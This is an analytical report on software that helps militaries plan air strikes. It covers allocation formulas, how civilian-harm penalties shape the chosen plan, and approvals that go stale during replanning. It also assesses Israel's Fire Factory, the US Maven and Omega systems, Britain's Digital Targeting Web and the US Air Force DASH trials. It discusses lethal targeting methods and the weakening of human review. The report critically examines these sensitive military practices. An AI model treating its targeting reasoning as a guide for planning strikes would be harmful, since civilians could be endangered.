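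In reinforcement learning, a program plays the simulated battle repeatedly and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. If the simulator has no hospital in it, the program learns nothing about avoiding one. Autenrieb and Ostermann think reinforcement learning's limited interpretability and need for large amounts of training data restrict its use in safety-critical missions. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) is by Park, Shim and Kim, who work for South Korea's defence ministry, a university and a defence research agency. They consider older systems that follow written rules easy to interpret, but see the lack of explanation in systems that learn directly from raw data as a serious problem where someone has to answer for the decision.

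Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, need the least preparation. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes one called COA-GPT. A commander gives it the mission in text or images, and it returns courses of action within seconds. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American programmes that use language models for similar drafting.

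Autenrieb and Ostermann's own system uses a language model to defend against incoming missiles. At set intervals, the simulation sends the model the positions of the interceptors, threats and defended sites, along with their priorities, and the model returns pairings of interceptors with threats. In an ordinary program, engineers would have to set weights for distance, speed and importance beforehand, and the researchers call such weights brittle. They report improved consistency and prioritisation in simulation. However, the model still has to trade off how near a threat is against how important it is, and a reviewer no longer has weights that show how it does so.

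A language model can instead turn the commander's order into constraints and pass them to a solver. This seems better for review, because a person can compare the constraints with the order line by line. The weak point is the translation. If the order is to leave a bridge alone until the market beside it has closed, and the model omits the closing time, the solver will optimize the plan without that limit and could schedule the strike while the market is open.

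Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these methods work on whole plans. Park and colleagues find few public evaluations of systems that automate the process from end to end, although the U.S. Air Force has compared machine-made plans with human ones in trials called DASH.

### Value judgements inside the calculation

No program can rank plans until someone has decided what counts as better. In the textbook formula, that decision is represented by Vⱼ, the value of each target. In the example with three weapons, the spare weapon went to the target worth 10 points. If an analyst raises the other target's value from 6 to 11, the spare weapon goes there instead, even though no fact about either target has changed, and the output will look as precise as before.

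A second goal makes the choice easier to see. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the goal of limiting the cost of the weapons fired to the usual goal of destroying targets. The result is a frontier of plans, none of which can improve on one goal without doing worse on the other, rather than a single best plan. Planners could treat civilian harm the same way, as with these four invented plans.

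| Plan | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 12 |
| Q | 85% | 4 |
| R | 70% | 1 |
| S | 80% | 6 |

Plan S is worse than Q on both counts, so nobody should choose it. Choosing between P, Q and R requires a judgment about how much each expected death should count against the chance of success. If the program subtracts a penalty from the chance of success for each expected death, it selects P when the penalty is below 0.625 percentage points, Q when it is between 0.625 and 5, and R when it is higher. Someone has to set the penalty, perhaps an engineer months earlier, and the commander who sees only the recommended plan may never learn what it was.

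Planners may prefer a limit to a penalty, since a limit doesn't require assigning a value to a life. But a limit of 12 expected deaths selects P, because the program does not penalize deaths below the limit. Choosing Q instead would avoid eight expected deaths but lose five percentage points.

Averages also hide differences in risk. Suppose one plan will almost certainly kill four civilians, and another has a 5% chance of killing 80 and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is four in both, so a program that uses only the average will treat them as equal, though many commanders would not. An average can also hide a small chance of losing a whole formation of aircraft and their crews.

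The planning horizon is how far ahead the program counts consequences. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for three days. A program that looks one day ahead will find that cutting the hospital's power does no harm. The horizon can also change the first move. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a defender who fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and sees the results before the next. If the defender aims to stop two incoming threats by a deadline, a later deadline means that more of the first round should go to the harder threat. They also compare this aim with clearing the attack as fast as possible and with wasting as few shots as possible, and find that the best simple rule depends on the aim.

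The options a commander never sees may matter most. The three highest-scoring plans are often close copies of one another, because small changes to the best plan usually lower its score only slightly, so a screen that shows those three offers little real choice. A commander could spend ten minutes comparing three versions of P with different take-off times and never learn that Q existed. Software could instead show one plan from each part of the frontier, which would at least reveal the trade-off. Even then, a constraint can remove an option before any comparison begins. For example, if the staff require every attack to take place within 24 hours, the screen will never show the option of waiting for better intelligence.

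### When replanning outdates an approval

Dynamic versions of the assignment problem update the pairings after each round, as results come in. This is useful because a plan that isn't updated as events unfold soon becomes dangerous. But a commander approves a plan based on the facts at the time.

The two-step plan shows how an approval can become outdated even when the plan stays the same. A commander approves both steps based on a 0.78 chance of success. Step 1 then fails. Step 2 is still scheduled for the same time with the same aircraft, but its chance of success is now 0.3. Software that alerts the commander only when the plan changes would not report this drop.

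If the program does respond, perhaps by finding a substitute for step 1, the commander has never seen the substitute. Repeated updates can also cause what Autenrieb and Ostermann call oscillation. When two plans score almost equally, each new report can change which one scores higher, and the program switches back and forth between them. By the time an officer has approved one plan, the program may have switched to the other. Engineers can penalize switching or freeze the steps that are about to begin, but the program will then sometimes keep a slightly worse plan.

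In theory a commander could approve all the changes in advance, because the mathematical solution to a dynamic problem is a *policy*, which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a situation is the set of threats still active, so 20 threats give more than a million situations, too many for anyone to read through. But the researchers also found that a simple rule, spreading the fire evenly over the remaining threats, did surprisingly well. It is the best possible policy when all the threats are equally hard to stop, and a commander could easily understand and approve it. However, the model concerns missile defence, where the defender wants to stop every threat. The result may not carry over to attacks on linked targets, where the commander has to choose what to hit and what to leave alone.

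For a strike plan, it might be more practical to grant approval with stated conditions. The approval would lapse if step 1 failed, a start time moved outside its window, a new target appeared, or the collateral damage estimate was too old. Software could check these conditions constantly and hold the attack until someone had reviewed the plan again. But the staff would have to think of the conditions beforehand, and a failure nobody had foreseen would not trigger any of them.

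### The air tasking cycle as a case study

*Beyond Targeting*, the Georgetown study of the 72-hour air tasking cycle, considers where this kind of software would fit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that it could reliably choose weapons or plan individual missions, and they leave those tasks to experienced people. They call aircraft allocation "ideally suited" to it. They estimate that a program could generate an allocation in minutes, and that the stage might take a few hours with review and corrections. It now takes 12 to 18 hours, by their inference from a 2005 Air Force thesis.

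The larger gain would be in late changes. Headquarters locks the target list 36 hours before execution, and after that a new mission has to take aircraft from other missions, which then need replacements. Planners can work through these effects by hand only in the simplest cases. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, describes the same chain of effects. Switching to a more distant target may require different aircraft or weapons, which changes the crews, flight plans and fuel. Planning an assault typically involves about 40 specialists. According to the report, AI works through such changes instantly, but several military officials quoted in it fear that people will rely too heavily on the results.

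Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle is access to data on the force's own aircraft, crews, weapons and fuel, and that writing the software would be easier. Much of this data sits in the spreadsheets of individual squadrons, whose staff may worry that outsiders will misread it or find mistakes in it. Suppose a program finds two suitable aircraft and two free pilots for a mission with a weapon that only specially qualified crews may use. If only the squadron records those qualifications, the program can't determine whether the mission is possible until somebody asks the squadron. A reviewer at headquarters would lack the same information and might not notice, because the plan would look complete.

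The Pentagon identified the problem in a defence review twenty years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its components to open up their data. Progress so far looks limited. The two researchers found newer Air Force planning tools in public sources, but they believe only one, a software suite called KRADOS, runs on live data in working air operations centres.

They recommend making the data available first, then trying the tools in command centres during real operations. One risk they identify is that leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people complex judgements still require.

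The comparison with parcel companies holds for part of the problem. Delivery firms also have too few vehicles, fixed time windows and constant late changes, and their software handles these. But strikes in a plan may depend on one another, whereas a parcel is worth the same to its recipient whether or not the neighbour's arrives. The proposed system would leave those dependencies to people, because it would start from a target list and mission packages that staff had already designed. The scheduler will follow a rule that the radar must be disabled before the bombers arrive, but if staff forget to enter that rule, it may send the bombers first to save fuel.

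## Which known systems produce plans and which produce lists

Published methods show that a computer can schedule linked attacks, but not whether any armed force relies on one to do so. The public evidence about what armed forces use consists of official announcements, company demonstrations and a fairly small number of news reports. This evidence is good for the first four of the five levels of output: detections, target lists, ranked lists, and lists paired with weapons. There is much less evidence for the fifth level, an ordered plan that changes with events.

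It can be hard to tell whether a system produces plans, partly because a timetable can look like a plan. If a program is reported to "schedule" strikes, we know that it sets times for them, but not whether it accounts for which actions depend on others.

### Fire Factory

The best evidence of a system in use that does more than pair targets with weapons comes from Israel. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes two programs the Israeli military uses one after the other. The first searches large amounts of data and recommends targets for air strikes. The second, Fire Factory, starts from targets the military has already approved. It calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule.

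That puts Fire Factory at level four at least. It belongs at level five if its schedule accounts for dependencies between raids, but the description would also fit a very large timetable of unrelated raids.

An Israeli official told Bloomberg that people vet and approve both individual targets and air raid plans (reprinted in The Japan Times, 2023). By this account, a person approves the plan separately from the targets in it. But whoever approves the plan receives targets that somebody else has already approved, perhaps long before. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) write in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* that Israel "banks" targets ahead of a conflict, in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. If the updating misses a building that has changed hands, Fire Factory will schedule an attack on it as it would for any other target.

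The date of Fire Factory's first use is slightly uncertain. Bloomberg wrote in July 2023 that the military had started using AI for these jobs. The Japan Times text is the same report, so it does not independently confirm this. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, says Fire Factory was first used in combat in the 2021 operations against Gaza. Both accounts could be right if the early use was limited. IEMed also distinguishes Fire Factory, which plans air strikes, from the better-known Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, which help create profiles of targets. Because the military would not comment on specific operations, outsiders cannot compare a proposed schedule with the raid that followed.

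### What Maven does

Much more is publicly known about the American Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the software.

In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. Image-recognition programs mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user picks one and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm helps by proposing and ranking the options. The user can then order the attack and watch its effects on the same screen. These functions put the system at level four, but only for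 one target at a time.

Maven also ranks targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the software reviews the damage reports and produces new lists within minutes. It responds to events, but it produces a new list rather than a revised plan. For example, a radar that survives the first attack may return to the top of the list without anyone holding back the bombers that needed it destroyed to fly safely.

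Official language makes Maven sound more like a planner than it seems to be. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that users now go from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" to carrying it out, in one system instead of eight or nine. He seems to have used "course of action" to mean only the way to attack a given target, because Klare's summary of the speech mentions the best-placed unit, the direction of attack and the munitions.

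There are some signs that AI systems do more than produce lists. Palantir's documents list six baseline capabilities, including "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution". Deliberate targeting produces the master air attack plan, so this function might well link and order strikes. It might also only help staff prepare target files, and CSIS gives only its name. The Wall Street Journal report on Iran is better evidence, because it describes AI working out how a changed target affects aircraft, crews and fuel. These are real connections between missions, but they are logistical. A program can work out that a new target needs another tanker without working out which target's loss would make the next attack worthwhile.

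### Maven's language models

Large language models have expanded what Maven can draft. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. According to CSIS, the video showed capabilities that Palantir was then planning.

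Palantir now also supplies tools that let users set up their own assistants, or build functions that run on a language model, without writing code. If headquarters adopt these tools, Maven's output will vary from one headquarters to another. One might build a tool that drafts linked strikes while another uses the map and ranked lists, so classifying Maven as a system that produces only plans or only lists would be wrong for one of them.

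Maven has so far used Anthropic's Claude for this work, but the model is being replaced. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Klare reports that OpenAI and others will take over Anthropic's role, but CSIS considers it unclear whose models Maven will use. What officers have learned about the quality of Claude's suggestions may not apply to its replacement.

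### What 5,000 targets a day means

The most quoted figures about Maven are for its speed. In an interview for GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites a similar claim from her book, in which an anonymous NGA official credits the models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. Manson reported both claims, and both give a factor of five, so they are probably one piece of evidence.

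"Process" could mean that Maven detects 5,000 objects, lists them, or pairs them all with weapons, and these involve very different amounts of checking. Five thousand a day is about one every 17 seconds. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, the checks would take about 417 hours of work a day, which would require 17 to 18 people on duty around the clock. A large headquarters could staff that, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people are approving targets without checking them.

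A count of targets is even weaker evidence about plans, because it leaves out the connections between targets. Going from 1,000 targets to 5,000 multiplies the number of separate checks by five but the number of possible pairs by about 25, so a staff that had kept up with checking each target could easily have fallen behind on checking the connections.

CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The 2003 cell handled time-critical targets, which appear at short notice and disappear again. So this comparison, too, is about how fast a team can find a target and pair it with a weapon, not the order of strikes in a campaign. It also compares results from exercises with the performance of a cell in a real war.

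People who have studied Maven disagree about whether this speed weakens human review. CSIS says the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can easily check the machine's labels in the interface. Manson thinks the ability to verify is eroding. She describes an army artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, but it counts against CSIS's reasoning, since users may skip a check even when it is easy. Error rates from before and after Maven's introduction would be better evidence than either.

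Some of Palantir's safeguards also check targets one at a time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a company demonstration of a tool that searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a proposed target. The tool always consults the global no-strike list, and the user chooses the distance and any additional data. The additional data could reveal an outdated entry on the list if it is newer. A hospital ten miles away that draws its power from the target would fall outside the search area.

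Maven is past the experimental stage. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

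### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced a more ambitious project, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. It will connect officers with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agents are to analyse operational data, recommend courses of action and take over coordination that people now do by hand across separate systems. Stanley's office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The first uses include "predictive targeting". *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and turn what they find into "structured decision options" within seconds.

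The announcement is hard to place on the scale because a "decision option" could be a complete strike plan or a choice between two aircraft. Edwards also reports that testing and operational evaluation are still to come. The announcement is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but it doesn't justify counting Agent Network among the systems that already plan strikes.

Stanley said the network would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". This promise clearly covers the choice of a target, but it may not cover a change in the order of attacks on targets that a commander has already approved. An agent that scans for news all day would often have reason to propose such changes. MeriTalk reports that the department wants to keep people in "supervisory roles", which sounds closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop, although a press summary is weak evidence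 for this.

### Omega

Smack Technologies, an American company, makes the clearest claim to have built a level-five program. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, told Military Times that its software, Omega, is meant to work out which targets to strike and how to sequence the strikes over a month or two to systematically degrade an enemy force.

In the video, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and sets limits such as which units to use and their boundaries. Omega then produces an overall plan and detailed workflows, with several options and the pros and cons of each. During the operation, the commander can adjust the plan as intelligence reports, stock lists or weather forecasts come in. Markoff said a staff may take a month to build the long plan by hand.

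He faced the problem he wants to solve as a Marine in Mosul in 2016, when he had thousands of potential targets and too few munitions. He had to work out in his head whether to hit a target now or keep a weapon overhead in case a more important one appeared, and every bomb he used changed what he could do about the next target. The textbook weapon-target formula cannot represent that choice because it treats all weapons as fired at once. A planner that looks a month ahead can represent it if it has a forecast of which targets will appear, but in war that forecast may be poor.

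Markoff said that Omega's output looks like what a human would create, and that Omega runs calculations too complicated to do on a whiteboard. The familiar format makes a plan easy to read, whether the plan is good or bad. A commander who doubts a calculation can't redo it that way and will have to rely on the listed pros and cons, which come from the same program.

All of this comes from Markoff, who has a product to sell. Smack chose the scenario for its own video, so viewers can't tell from it how Omega would cope with a wrong map or an enemy who moves. Markoff said that Smack has contracts with three branches of the American armed forces, hopes to have contracts with all six by the end of the year, and is moving from prototype to production. Such contracts would show that the services are interested, but not that a commander has used Omega to order real strikes.

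### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is a British plan to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the armed forces. POST, which briefs the British Parliament on science and technology, describes it as a series of interconnected systems still in development, with £1 billion announced to support it. A government review called for a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. But *Military Intelligence* (Pollard, 2026), a defence minister's written answer to Parliament, says the first version will consist of "the digitisation of selected targeting processes" and gives no date for the rest. In one of POST's two invented examples, which reaches level four, a radar detects a tank, a drone confirms it, and the system matches it with the best weapon nearby.

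The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a list of problems for industry to solve, gives the fullest official account of what the web should eventually do. The ministry asks for software that identifies targets automatically from every source, ranks them by risk and by the mission's aims, and supports the planning of courses of action. In one entry, it also asks for tools that find vulnerabilities in complex systems and compare the effects of attacking them in different ways, which is close to the analysis of linked targets on which a strike plan depends. These are requests, so the ministry probably does not have such software yet.

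British documents also differ on the role of humans, and a designer could build quite different software from each position. The Challenge Book states that humans need to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The quoted phrase literally describes the humans, though the drafters presumably meant the software. In the same month, according to Tollast and colleagues, the ministry's targeting officials showed companies slides listing "automation by default, human by exception" as a principle. By June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) was citing a Financial Times report that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

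The army has a more concrete programme, Asgard, to help soldiers find and strike targets at greater distances. DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, says it awarded contracts in January 2025 and that a prototype was in use at a NATO exercise in Estonia four months later. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reported that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will work on Asgard's decision-making software over four years. The stated purpose is faster decisions, which is compatible with any of the upper levels.

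For comparison, POST mentions Ukraine's DELTA, which is already in use at scale. It has a module for "planning and directing the fire operations of military units", and the Ukrainian government says it supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. "Planning" here might mean sequencing strikes or assigning a gun to a target.

### Have armed forces moved from lists to plans?

| System | Output, as described | Status | Who says so | Strength of the evidence |
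|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Factory (Israel) | Approved targets assigned to aircraft, with munition loads and a schedule: level 4, perhaps 5 | In use | Israeli officials, through Bloomberg Law; IEMed | Moderate: one detailed report, and a second account that dates its first use |
| Maven: ranking and pairing (US) | Detections, ranked lists, weapons proposed for each target: levels 1 to 4 | In use | Pentagon officials and demonstrations, through CSIS and Klare | Strong on functions, weak on accuracy |
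| Maven: "deliberate planning" (US) | Unknown, perhaps level 5 | Listed as a baseline capability | Palantir's documents, through CSIS | Weak: a name only |
| Agent Network (US) | Courses of action and "decision options": level unclear | Announced, with testing to come | The Pentagon, through MeriTalk and Edwards | Strong that the project exists, weak on its output |
| Omega (US) | Strikes sequenced over a month or two and adjusted as events unfold: level 5 | Moving from prototype to production | The chief executive, through Military Times | Weak: a seller's claim and video |
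| Digital Targeting Web (UK) | Targets matched with weapons, help with courses of action: level 4 or above sought | In development | UK Ministry of Defence; POST | Strong on status; the output is an aim |
| Asgard (UK) | Help with finding targets and deciding on attacks: level unclear | Prototype tried in an exercise | DE&S; Computer Weekly | Moderate on status, weak on output |
| DELTA (Ukraine) | Planning and direction of fire: level unclear | In use | Ukraine's government, through POST | Weak on output |

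The claim that armed forces have moved from lists to plans is therefore about half right. Software in use today ranks targets and proposes weapons for them, and Fire Factory very probably sets attack times as well. Software that also links attacks by their effects and reorders them when one fails appears most clearly in Omega's advertising and in trials such as the U.S. Air Force's DASH series. All the systems in the table are American, Israeli, British or Ukrainian, so the table does not show how advanced Chinese planning software is.

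Armed forces may not be aiming directly for plans, since the goals they announce tend to be numbers of targets. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day. They warn that fast targeting by many separate units could wear an enemy down without attacking what holds its forces together. In this way, software that is excellent at level four could increase the number of strikes while making them less planned as a whole.

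If a headquarters sends out several hundred pairings in a day, the order of the strikes depends on which aircraft is free and which officer clicks first. Nobody reviews that order because nobody proposed it, yet one strike can still spoil or endanger another. If a program displays a proposed order, a reviewer can at least object to it.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot check the points that matter most here about the systems in use: whether Fire Factory's schedule contains dependencies, what Maven's "deliberate planning" function does, and how often officers change or refuse the software's proposals. CSIS learned of Maven's planning function only from documents that Palantir has not published.

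Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this information secret, because an enemy who knew that every later attack depended on destroying one radar would defend that radar above all. But an enemy would learn very little from the share of proposals that reviewers altered last year, or from the average time they spent reviewing. Tollast and colleagues find that detailed public data on such checks is scarce, and they hope that armed forces assess the matter internally.

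Secrecy also distorts the public evidence. Companies advertise their most advanced functions to win orders, and ministries announce projects early to attract money and partners. Neither has much reason to describe a planning tool that already works in a classified headquarters. The public evidence probably makes unfinished systems look more capable than they are, and it could omit a finished one altogether.

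## Trials that compare machine-made plans with human plans

Armed forces disclose little about their planning software, but the U.S. Air Force has announced results from trials in which people and software worked on the same kinds of problems. It calls each trial a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and military programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The battle managers try the software in simulated combat.

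The trials follow a 2022 scheme called the Transformational Model. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each of the first three trials dealt with one of the 13: what to do about an object, which weapon to use on it, and how to carry out the attack. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three in a larger trial called MASH.

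| Trial | Task | Speed and quantity, as announced | Quality, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what action to take | Seven times as fast with software, with three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | People: 3 options in about 16 minutes. Software: 10 in about 8 seconds | On par with people; about 70% valid for one tool |
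| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | People: 48% viable. Best tool: 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One operator's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figure | No figure |

### DASH-1

American and Canadian battle managers took part in DASH-1 with programmers from four companies and the Air Force. The battle managers had to work out which actions towards an object were permissible, possible and desirable (Edwards, 2025, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*). They first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

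Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports initial results showing that the staff worked faster and dealt with twice as many problems when they had the software. The Air Force counted three times as many valid solutions, or about one and a half times as many for each problem.

The run without AI came first, so the battle managers had already practised when they got the software. The second scenario may also have been easier. Practice is very unlikely to have made anyone seven times as fast, but it could explain part of the smaller gains. The Air Force could have separated the effect of the software from that of practice by giving half the crews the software in their first run.

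### DASH-2 and the unworkable options

In DASH-2, programmers from six companies and the Air Force wrote software that ranked the weapons available for a target somebody had already identified. Its output was at the fourth level, a list paired with weapons, although news reports called the results battle plans. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in the trial, gave an example of a harder match that needed weapons on two aircraft, support from an intelligence aircraft, and a data link.

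The reported speed-up depends heavily on what one counts. The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who worked with the team running the trials. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the software produced each option about 400 times as fast as people did. His figures also imply that the software finished its set of options 120 times as fast but produced only about three times as many. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different runs, or Ohlund may have counted the time people took to choose.

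The accounts also seemed to disagree about the quality of the machine's plans. The official announcement, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days later, General Claude told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were viable and valid. The Air Force did not announce a human figure for DASH-2. If it was also 70%, the software would match human accuracy, but three of its ten options would be unworkable, compared with about one of the three that people wrote. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of those were bad, a battle manager would have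 about 90 bad options to avoid per problem.

General Claude also described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives an example in which the software proposes using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The aircraft might be in range and the weapon powerful enough, so a reviewer would notice the problem only if they considered the clouds. In this example the software leaves out a relevant fact, which may be harder to spot than the invented facts suggested by "hallucinations" in the headline.

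Programmers can correct such an omission once somebody finds it. Ohlund said one change would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, but this was a projection, not a trial result. General Claude likewise blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account.

The software ranked its options, so a busy battle manager would probably look mainly at the first few. It would help to know how often the top option was sound and how often the battle manager chose a sound one. The Air Force may have this information, because the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software. But the accuracy figures the Air Force announced describe only the software's recommendations.

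### DASH-3

The task in DASH-3 was to produce courses of action, meaning here sequences of steps that fit the commander's intent. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, intelligence and attacks on air defences. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, and seven teams supplied software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists some of the problems: planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship.

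The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, attributes the 97% to "the best in machine-class solutions" and the 48% to people in general. It gives no figures for the other tools. The top score among several tools also tends to overstate the winner's true rate, as it does when a program picks the best of many simulated plans. If all seven tools had a true rate of 85% and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, luck would typically raise the best score to about 93%. That effect is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but a typical tool may have scored well below 97%. It would be fairer to compare the middle-ranking tool with the middle-ranking crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

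The human participants also worked under difficult conditions. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under pressure, with an hour to solve problems that involved several services. They had to use unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% figure is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would perform on familiar problems.

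However, a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and time pressure, and as far as the published accounts show, the companies had not seen the trial's problems in advance either. People and software started from the same briefing, about 20 pages with spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Software would probably keep this advantage in a fairer trial.

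But the winning tool's developers first had to put all the briefing's data into a consistent format, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written passages into a form the program could use. The time of under a minute apparently excludes this work. In a headquarters where squadrons keep their own spreadsheets, somebody would have to repeat much of it whenever the data changed.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand, a practice called white carding. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes weather as a key focus of DASH-3, whereas Ohlund said in the official account that it was not a primary one. Closing an airfield tests whether a program can find another route, but not whether it accounts for cloud degrading an infrared sensor. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that anyone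 had corrected the kind of mistake General Claude described after DASH-2.

Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan with no invented facts can still omit something important. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the machine's output "about 80% solutions", meaning a good foundation that still needed work. She may have been using a different tool from the one that scored 97%. Both figures could also describe the same plans, if the evaluators passed any workable plan and Nguyen was judging completeness. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Building courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in battle management.

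The two-week deadline could bias the results in either direction. With more time, developers could build in more checks, as General Claude expected. But in DASH-2, company staff often sat next to the battle managers and used their comments to improve the software between runs. A program tuned so closely to one group's scenarios may do worse on others.

### What "viable" means

The official accounts do not define "viability and tactical validity". A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks explains it as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and force composition. Ohlund similarly listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route as factors the software considered. So a viable plan is one that the available forces could carry out. "Tactical validity" presumably means that an experienced officer would also find the tactics sound.

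A plan that evaluators rate viable can still be disastrous. Suppose a database lists a building as a command post, but it is now a school. The software assigns an aircraft with enough fuel and a bomb suited to the building, and it schedules a jammer to arrive on time. An evaluator who checked the fuel, timing and forces would rate the plan viable. The rating can't reveal the mistake because the software takes the target's identity as given, and in a trial the scenario's writers decide what each target is.

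A viable plan is not necessarily lawful either. The Transformational Model puts the question of what is permissible in an earlier step, which DASH-1 tested, so a program that builds courses of action can start from targets that have already passed. But the number of civilians at risk depends partly on the weapon, the time and the direction of attack, which the later steps determine. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors battle managers weigh when they choose a weapon. The announcements of DASH-2 and DASH-3 give no separate score for that risk.

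The rating also doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch a bad plan. At 97%, about one plan in 33 fails. A reviewer who has just approved thirty good plans may check the next one less carefully, a form of automation bias. The Air Force could test for this by mixing faulty plans with sound ones and counting how many faulty plans reviewers approve, but none of its announcements mentions such a test.

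Reviewers may also end up doing less of the planning. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human on the loop makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made, prioritised and sequenced all the recommendations. That person is still in the loop by the usual definition, but would be judging plans without having helped to build them.

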